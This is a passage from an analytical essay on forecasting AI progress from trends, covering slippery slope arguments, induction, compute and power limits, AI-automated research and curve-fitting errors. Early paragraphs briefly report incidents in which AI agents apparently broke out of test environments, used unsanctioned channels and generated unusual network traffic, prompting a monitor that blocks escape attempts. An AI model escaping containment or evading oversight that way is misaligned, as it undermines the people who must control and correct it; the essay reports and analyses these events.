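Some of the summer's events led to others, but mostly by prompting disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it announced the results on 30 July. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that day, "It happened again!" and added that this was becoming something of a pattern. Although the disclosure was new, Anthropic's earliest known incidents dated from January and April, before OpenAI's agents began using their message board in May. Reading the announcements as a sequence of worsening events therefore gets the order of the incidents wrong.

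This link is another reason for caution about the number of cases, since a search prompted by one incident is likely to turn up similar ones. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. An expert in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) notes that the public can't know whether such things had already happened a hundred times that year. The British discovery is more independent, because it began when the institute's own security monitoring detected unusual traffic.

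A trend argument relies on a chain when each development is supposed to bring about the next, until something terrible happens. This is a slippery slope argument, which logic textbooks often list as a fallacy. Walton (2015) defends it in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* and sets out what a complete one needs. Someone is considering a first step, which would lead to a second, and so on. The person can stop at any time at first, but loses that ability somewhere in a grey zone with no clear edges. The steps end in catastrophe, so the person shouldn't take the first one.

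Walton's model case is a father who warns his daughter against trying heroin even once. He can explain that pleasure drives the early stage and withdrawal symptoms drive the later one. She can't know when she would lose control, because people differ in how quickly they become addicted. The argument is reasonable because it has all its parts and the evidence supports them.

Most slippery slope arguments leave parts out. When the British Parliament voted in 2015 to allow a treatment that creates babies with genetic material from three people, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks the reply succeeds as things stand, because the opponents had named only the first and last steps. It is also important to ask whether a clear rule could stop the slide halfway, since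 the law often provides one.

IST's levels of loss of control rank incidents by how serious they are. A reader who learns that the world has reached Level 2 out of 5 may assume that each level leads to the next, even when nobody has argued for this. The ranking isn't evidence that a Level 2 incident makes a Level 3 incident more likely, and someone who believes that it does needs to explain how.

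The law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision that a person might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one the person opposes. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) describes several ways this can happen. The first decision can lower the cost of the second. For example, once a city has paid for street cameras, adding face recognition is cheap. A weakly enforced law can create pressure for harsher enforcement. An exception for one group can lead others to demand equal treatment. A new law can also change attitudes, because some people take what is legal as a guide to what is right. In a later post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh connects slippery slopes with path dependence, in which an early choice can change the course of later events.

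None of these mechanisms needs a point of no return. Volokh's definition requires only that one decision raise the probability of another, which makes it easier to test than Walton's and fits more cases. In *Slippery Slopes and Other Consequences* (2018), the philosopher Martin Hinton objects that both accounts are too broad to distinguish a slippery slope from any other argument about bad consequences. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) reserves the term for cases where taking the first step commits a person to accepting the next, or leaves no rational ground for opposing it. On this view, the warning about heroin describes a chain of bad effects and isn't a true slippery slope. This dispute over terminology matters less to a forecaster, who needs to know how probable each link is.

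Cases can also be linked by how people classify them, which Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) studied in three experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. They propose that accepting a borderline case can shift the boundary of a category, so that the next case also seems to fall inside it. This is more likely when the two ends of the slope resemble each other, which gives people a rational basis for finding some slopes more convincing than others. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) summarises the findings as showing that people's agreement depended on how probable they thought the steps were and how much the categories of the first action and the final outcome overlapped. Other research it cites found that agreement also depends on who is making the argument, which is a poorer guide to the truth.

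The British institute's account describes something like a slope, but it doesn't fit Walton's scheme because nobody took a second step. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The original decision became unsafe without anyone making a new one, so looking for the next bad decision would not have caught the problem. The institute's remedy is to stop granting internet access by default and require staff to justify it each time.

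### Multiplying the steps

A chain is only as probable as all its links together. If a forecast needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

An outcome that depends on several steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. This is easy to miss in a story, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked a second group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. On average, the second group gave a higher probability, even though the first question also covered floods caused by a California earthquake.

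Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the separate stages to argue that elaborate predictions are unlikely, but this can mislead them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. A 50% chance at each stage gives less than 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

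Yudkowsky's first objection is that each probability has to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, and people find it hard to take this in. A candidate who has survived the first two stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an even chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with 10%. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, just as before, but his chance of surviving all six is

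0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

The arithmetic is the same as for the three incidents in one test environment, but the effect is the opposite. A shared cause makes past cases weaker evidence than they look, but it makes it more likely that every step in a future chain will happen.

Yudkowsky's second objection is that a list of stages usually describes only one route to the outcome. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Here a shared cause lowers the chance of success, since a single obstacle might block all three routes. He also observes that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that are nearly certain. Someone who splits five steps into ten and still gives each one 80% lowers the total from 33% to 11% without any new evidence.

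Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still correct when each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and a writer who predicts a catastrophe by way of several steps should still give readers a figure for each. Conditional probabilities don't always rise as a chain goes on, because people react to the early steps. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to escape. OpenAI delayed the release of a new model. If such measures work, the first break-ins made the next ones less likely. Forecasters who treat each incident as a step towards a worse one have to allow for these measures, and sceptics have to allow for the possibility that they will fail for the same reasons as earlier safeguards.

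## What justifies expecting the pattern to continue

Even a fair list and count of past developments doesn't settle whether the next one will be like them. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that people who defend this inference by saying "the future has always resembled the past" are assuming what they need to prove. Yet some forecasts from past patterns are clearly better than others. Karl Popper, Nelson Goodman and John Norton each tried to explain why, and together their answers give a usable test.

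### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper accused thinkers who believed they had discovered the direction of history, Marx above all, of mistaking trends for laws. A law of nature rules something out everywhere and always. For example, no machine can run forever without a supply of energy. A trend is a fact about one time and place, such as the growth of a country's population. It lasts only while the conditions behind it last, so a population that has grown for centuries can start shrinking within a decade.

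Popper accepted some forecasts based on trends. If forecasters can state the conditions a trend depends on, they can make a testable claim that similar trends will follow whenever similar conditions hold. They also know to watch those conditions for changes.

The strongest objection to Popper's standard is that people forecast successfully from trends they can't explain. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to calculate fair prices for annuities, knowing very little about what killed people. Popper's standard is therefore too strict as a rule for when to act on a trend. But knowing the causes of death lets an insurer foresee that people will live longer when a city cleans up its water, instead of finding out from the death rates after losing money on annuities.

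Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because people would then know today what they will discover tomorrow. His argument applies to the content of discoveries more than to their pace. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years without knowing in advance how they would manage the later doublings.

### Goodman and the choice of pattern

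Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same cases always fit more than one continuation. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the date doesn't help decide between these predictions, because each emerald supports both.

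Growth curves raise the same problem without any invented words. Suppose one quantity grows exponentially for ever, and another starts out the same way but levels off at a ceiling along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. At any moment,

levelling quantity ÷ exponential quantity = 1 − (levelling quantity ÷ ceiling)

When a quantity growing along a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it initially followed. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as they easily can for the time horizons of the strongest AI models, nobody can reliably tell the two curves apart until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, when it can double at most once more.

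Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a record of successful use in predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" has such a record and "grue" doesn't. Critics object that this makes the soundness of a forecast depend on habits of speech. In AI forecasting, Goodman's rule would favour "panic", which people have used for centuries, over METR's "time horizon", even though "time horizon" has a much clearer meaning.

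### Norton on the facts that license an inference

Norton, a philosopher of science, argued in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that particular facts about the subject matter, rather than a universal rule, separate good inductive inferences from bad ones. He compared inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures.

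This also deals with the emerald problem. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb certain colours of light, and that process does not depend on when someone first looks at the stone.

Using facts to justify induction raises the problem of a regress. People learned by induction that elements are uniform, so that inference also needed facts to justify it, and those facts needed others. Norton replies that the facts support one another like the stones of an arch, and none has to come first. This may not satisfy a philosopher, but it is good enough for a forecaster whose supporting facts come from outside the list of cases. Someone who infers from a run of AI achievements that progress has momentum, and then cites that momentum to predict more achievements, has no such facts.

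The three accounts suggest a test for any trend argument. Whoever makes the argument should name the driver behind the past cases, show that it produced them, and show that it will persist.

### Training compute as a driver

The best-documented driver of AI progress is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

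Experiments provide evidence that compute produced the improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that their error in predicting text fell smoothly as compute rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Because the researchers set the amount of compute themselves, this is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. But useful abilities don't improve at a fixed rate as prediction error falls.

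Progress also depends on training methods, not just compute. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason before answering made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Nobody could have predicted the invention of that training method from compute trends. A single trend line through all the models averages two different processes, and it will mislead if another method arrives or reasoning training stops producing gains.

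*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives three reasons for trusting forecasts based on such inputs: compute follows the economics of hardware, scaling laws have held up empirically, and investors are making informed bets with their own money. The last reason is the weakest, because investors also had their own money in earlier technology booms that collapsed.

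### Power, chips and finance

Some sources of growth in compute run out after a few doublings. Companies have trained models for longer, for example, but a three-month run that doubled in length four times would take four years.

Electricity is a less absolute limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World, an energy news site. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported, with delays in grid connections and shortages of equipment holding back growth. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2030, it would rise about 1,800-fold. If chips also did ten times as much work per unit of electricity by then, twice the electricity would support 20 times as much computing, and the largest training run would need about 90 times its 2025 share of the world's data-centre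 power. That could happen if the share started well below 1%, but it would concentrate far more power on one project, and the agency says planned sites in Texas and Northern Virginia already far exceed what their grids can support.

Chips are scarce too. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC put AI's share of the world's available memory-chip capacity at about half. AI can double that share only once, and after that its use of memory chips can grow only as fast as total production. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about a third of the compute coming online in 2026, a share that could at most triple.

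Companies can build more factories and power stations if someone pays for them. Much of the money is borrowed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank of England considered the lending a growing risk to the financial system. Revenue, the healthier source, grew 3.2-fold at leading AI companies in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026).

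That apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. By Todd's account, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The growth rate rises because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger company, which can't be determined from the combined figures.

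### What ended the earlier AI booms

Sceptics also argue from a trend in funding. They say each earlier AI boom ended in an "AI winter", when funding dried up, so this one will too. Their list of booms is about as short as Aristotle's list of Persian kings, and the same test applies to it.

Funding for machine translation fell sharply after a committee advising the American government reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI programs handled toy problems but failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly, and Britain cut most of its AI research. A program that has to choose among ten options at each of 20 steps faces 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only three steps further ahead.

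The AI boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had collected from human specialists. Some saved their owners a lot of money, but the rules were expensive to maintain and useless outside a narrow range. Many of these programs ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and the American defence research agency cut its AI spending around the same time.

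The technical conditions that led to earlier AI winters have mostly gone. Extra computing power barely helped the programs that Lighthill criticised, but it reliably improves today's models, which learn from data instead of relying on rules written by engineers. Customers also now pay large and growing sums for the products. On this evidence, it looks unlikely that there will be another winter in which funders give up because the methods have stopped working.

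The financial condition behind the AI winters still partly holds. Lenders and shareholders are paying for equipment in expectation of profits that haven't arrived, and they could lose confidence while the technology is still improving. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, telecoms companies went bankrupt, but internet use kept growing every year. A similar crash in AI would slow the growth of compute, and probably of capability. Sceptics who cite the winters can reasonably expect interruptions, but the winters don't give them good reason to expect the technology to fail.

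### AI's part in AI research

AI systems may now help drive the trend, because companies use them to build the next generation. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that the most powerful systems are far away. Anthropic has estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading work under human supervision is not the same as automating it, but the increase is clearly a move toward automation.

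The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when they included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

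Whether AI caused the speed-up is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said that other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the acceleration better than its cause. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

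Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Such a jump might come from one unusually large model and never recur. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models released to METR's staff rule out a single jump because they continue the faster pace of improvement.

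Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, by contrast finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development, and says that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the company attributed its new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Yet on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

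These statements can both be true. Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google has. AI can also contribute substantially to a company's progress without speeding up the whole process, if harder problems or slower steps offset the gain. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking in an interview weeks after the report, without a measured baseline. METR's finding is good evidence about Anthropic, but the contrast with Google is a strong reason not to treat it as a rate for the industry.

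### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

A driver that has worked for a year may need to grow stronger just to keep working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, the methods have to make up the whole difference:

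speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth from compute ÷ earlier growth from methods)

If compute and methods had contributed equally before, methods must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

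With compute unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four. Researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, which raises the requirement further, and Cotra estimates that roughly tenfold labour is needed. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

The agreement is encouraging but not very strong. People judge their own speed badly. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. The result also depends on the square root. If labour counted for a quarter of research progress and compute for three quarters, the same two- to threefold speed-up would need 16 to 81 times as much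 labour.

Kwa, also of METR, examined what a rise in code output implies about the speed of research. If writing code takes half of researchers' time and every piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. So if useful code has more than doubled, the other work can't limit output that strictly. But the increase shows little about research if much of the new code is useless.

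Cotra says a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, help from AI must grow faster than ideas become harder to find, and experiments must have enough compute, which depends on power stations and chip factories. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

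### From mathematics to AI research

Some forecasters extend a trend from one field to another. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) extends one from mathematics to AI development. AI models struggled with high-school competition problems in 2024 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

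The inference depends on a common cause of progress in both fields. Patel suggests that this is AI's ability to work very persistently on well-defined problems and connect ideas from many areas, which works best where a computer can check the answers. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has so far shown little sign of asking powerful mathematical questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel argues that this limitation supports his case. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so solving a long list of stated problems gives them only part of what they want. The same skill should be worth more to AI companies, which want models that work better and care little about theory.

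Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which appeared in 2017. Researchers already knew its main ingredient, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. But this example is a success chosen in hindsight. To judge how far recombining ideas would have taken the field, we would also need to know which combinations looked just as promising in 2015 and failed.

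The two fields differ most in how easily results can be checked. When Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define a measure of progress that models can't game, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that several exist already. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answers part of the objection. But while a proof-checking program can often settle within minutes whether a proof is correct, a change that lowers a small model's prediction error may not help a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. Models also did badly in METR's November tests at designing AI evaluations, the skill Wu was asking about.

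Mathematics has a similar problem. One theme of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, is that it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. So the trend in proofs is good evidence about the parts of AI research that resemble proofs, such as speeding up a program whose output is already known, but much weaker evidence about choosing which expensive experiment to run.

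Patel also cites a study, which he helped fund, of publicly released training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and most of the improvement from data came from filtering text and generating it artificially. Machine learning specialists can do that work without experts in other subjects. This makes it more plausible that AI could take over the work behind much of the past progress. However, the study covered only the first stage of training and could not include companies' private data.

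Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research needs computing power for experiments as well as intelligence, so faster thinking alone would soon stop helping. Both consider their disagreement fairly small, and a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds.

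The most informative evidence would come from a year in which AI did more and more of the research while the compute for experiments stopped growing. Patel's argument implies that progress would stay fast, while Erdil's implies that it would slow. No company would choose to limit its compute this way, but a shortage of power or credit could force one to.

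## How far a measured trend can be projected

To project a measured trend, a forecaster chooses a form for the curve, fits it to the data, extends it to a future date and states the likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use solar panels as an example. The price of a panel fell by about 10% a year from 1980 and reached $0.82 per watt in 2013. A forecaster in 2013 who chose an exponential form would have multiplied that price by 0.9 for each year ahead, which gives 29 cents after ten years. Calculating this figure is much easier than knowing whether an exponential is the right form and how far from 29 cents the price might end up.

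### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

The table shows how long an S-curve can look like an exponential. Its three quantities are invented, and each starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 891 |

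In year 5 the three values are within about 3% of each other, and few measurements are precise enough to tell them apart. By year 13 the largest is nine times the smallest.

Curve-fitting software will estimate a ceiling even from the early years alone. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, Wagenvoort (2026) tested such estimates by simulating 10,000 S-curves with a known ceiling and fitting a curve to only the part below 5% of it. With the method best suited to the data, the median estimate was 40% of the true ceiling. The median estimate also put the bend, where growth starts to slow, seven years away when it was really ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. A more common method, non-linear least squares, picks the curve with the smallest squared gaps from the raw values. Its median was closer, at 70%, but the middle half of its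 estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The better-suited method's estimates of the growth rate stayed roughly right throughout, so an early S-curve can give a decent forecast of the next few years but a poor one of the ceiling.

Van den Bulte and Lilien report in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that, in studies of how new products spread, the estimated maximum number of adopters is often close to the number who had already adopted the product when the data ended. A forecast for the Covid-19 pandemic also put the ceiling too low. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper published in July 2020 predicted a peak that October and about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By the following year there had been at least ten times as many. A fitted curve that levels off just after the latest data is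 therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, because such fits tend to level off there whether or not growth is slowing.

Forecasters do better when they have evidence about the ceiling from outside the series they are projecting. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected growth curves for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found them very similar in shape. In their tests, forecasts based on this shared shape were typically within a factor of two of the truth, even when they started from 5% of the curve and extended decades ahead.

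That success would be hard to repeat for AI capability. A technology stops spreading when it runs out of users or demand, and this collection contains only technologies that have matured. Nobody has 120 finished curves for anything like METR's time horizon, so there is no record of where such curves usually level off. Even for solar power, which is much more like the technologies in the collection, the team's 90% range for annual output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

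### Rival laws of falling costs

A hindcast can compare different forms of trend by using each to forecast past data from what was known at the time. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues did this for rival laws of falling cost, using data on 62 technologies. A generalised version of Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while Wright's law says that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind".

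Wright's law, which predicts cost from total production, and Moore's law, which predicts it from time, forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall every three years, so both laws give the same curve. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Agreement between them therefore adds little support to a forecast.

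The same problem affects forecasts of AI. Training compute has grown steadily for years, so a trend of capability against time would fit about as well as a trend of capability against compute. The two would give different forecasts only if compute growth slowed, which is the case forecasters most need to get right.

### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a simple exponential forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

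log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

In a random walk with drift, the logged cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a new random shock, the noise. Many forecasters instead draw a straight line through the logged costs and treat each year's departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, nothing pulls the cost back to the line, so an unexpectedly expensive year raises the forecast for every later year.

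If *m* is the number of past intervals used to estimate the drift, and τ is the number of years ahead, the model gives

expected squared error ÷ noise² = ((*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3)) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which no forecaster can avoid. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows faster because that error puts the forecast further off every year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the two terms add up to 10 + 20 = 30 with five past intervals and 10 + 5 = 15 with twenty.

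The factor in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the noise from the same few points. It is 2 for five intervals and about 1.1 for twenty, so the full figures are 60 and about 17. With yearly noise of about 15%, as in solar prices, a ten-year forecast would typically be too high or too low by a factor of 3.2 with five past intervals, and by a factor of 1.8 with twenty.

When τ is larger than *m* in this formula, the error from the slope exceeds the error from future shocks. Someone who projects a trend further ahead than the record goes back is therefore relying mostly on a poorly known slope. The formula also works only when *m* is greater than 3. With three intervals or fewer (four data points or fewer), the expected squared error is infinite. The forecast may still be right, but no one can estimate from the data how wrong it might be. The three disclosures that IST grouped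 together have only two intervals between them and no common unit. Even with one, they couldn't support a rate of increase with a usable margin of error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and polyester. At each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple model assumes that each year's shock is independent, but good years tended to follow good years. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors closely matched the observed ones. Using more past years also reduced the errors, up to 16 intervals, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies.

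These results apply to technologies that were already known to be improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, which included years that a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. They dropped nuclear power because its costs had risen, so their error figures leave out the mistake of a forecaster in the 1960s who expected it to become cheaper. The figures therefore understate the risk of projecting a young technology's costs.

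Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had noisier costs, with noise roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The speed of AI progress is therefore no reason to expect it to be smooth.

The errors can go in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that costs fell less than forecast when the forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and data-driven models had predicted.

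Farmer and Lafond expected that data on production, patents or research spending would, over time, improve on forecasts from a simple trend. Research has since moved in that direction. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, including work on production, adoption and networks of patents. With these models, a forecaster who has a short record can borrow information from other technologies and other kinds of data instead of waiting for more. When no such information exists, the error from a short record remains.

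### How often trends break

Sometimes a series jumps well above its earlier path. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. In 12 of those 15, a jump that large was also a clear departure from a well-established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Other famous advances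 caused no jump of even ten years. Deaths from syphilis didn't drop suddenly with penicillin, and the ratings of the best chess programs rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018.

These shares are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. However, it examined some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed some jumps in them. The figure of 20 out of 38 therefore does not show that any given trend has a 53% chance of breaking.

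The size of a jump above a trend also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had already been accelerating along a steeper curve called a hyperbola. Anyone who claims that a trend has broken should therefore say which curve they expected.

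For long-range projection, a lasting change in slope can matter more than a jump. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 broke the airspeed record by enough to put it 19 years ahead of its previous trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, and afterwards it rose by 129. A forecaster who had allowed for the jump but kept the old slope would have been more than 1,000 miles an hour too low ten years later.

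AI's recent surprises have been small on AI Impacts' scale, which measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, so a ten-year jump would multiply it more than 100,000-fold. No new model has come close to a jump of that size. In 2026, people argued about the slope of the trend and whether it was about to flatten.

### The case for a plateau in 2026

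*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fitted a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. It used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve and placed the bend far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one that placed the bend at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

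Their main proposal has two parts. They suggest that the basic abilities of language models levelled off because training ever larger models became too expensive. Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, then kept the overall numbers rising. In their model the two multiply:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model has a base term and a reasoning term, each of which follows its own S-curve over time. The reasoning term is zero for AI models that don't use reasoning, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. In the fitted model, the curve for base abilities bends at 21 November 2024 and the curve for reasoning bends at 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it and levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

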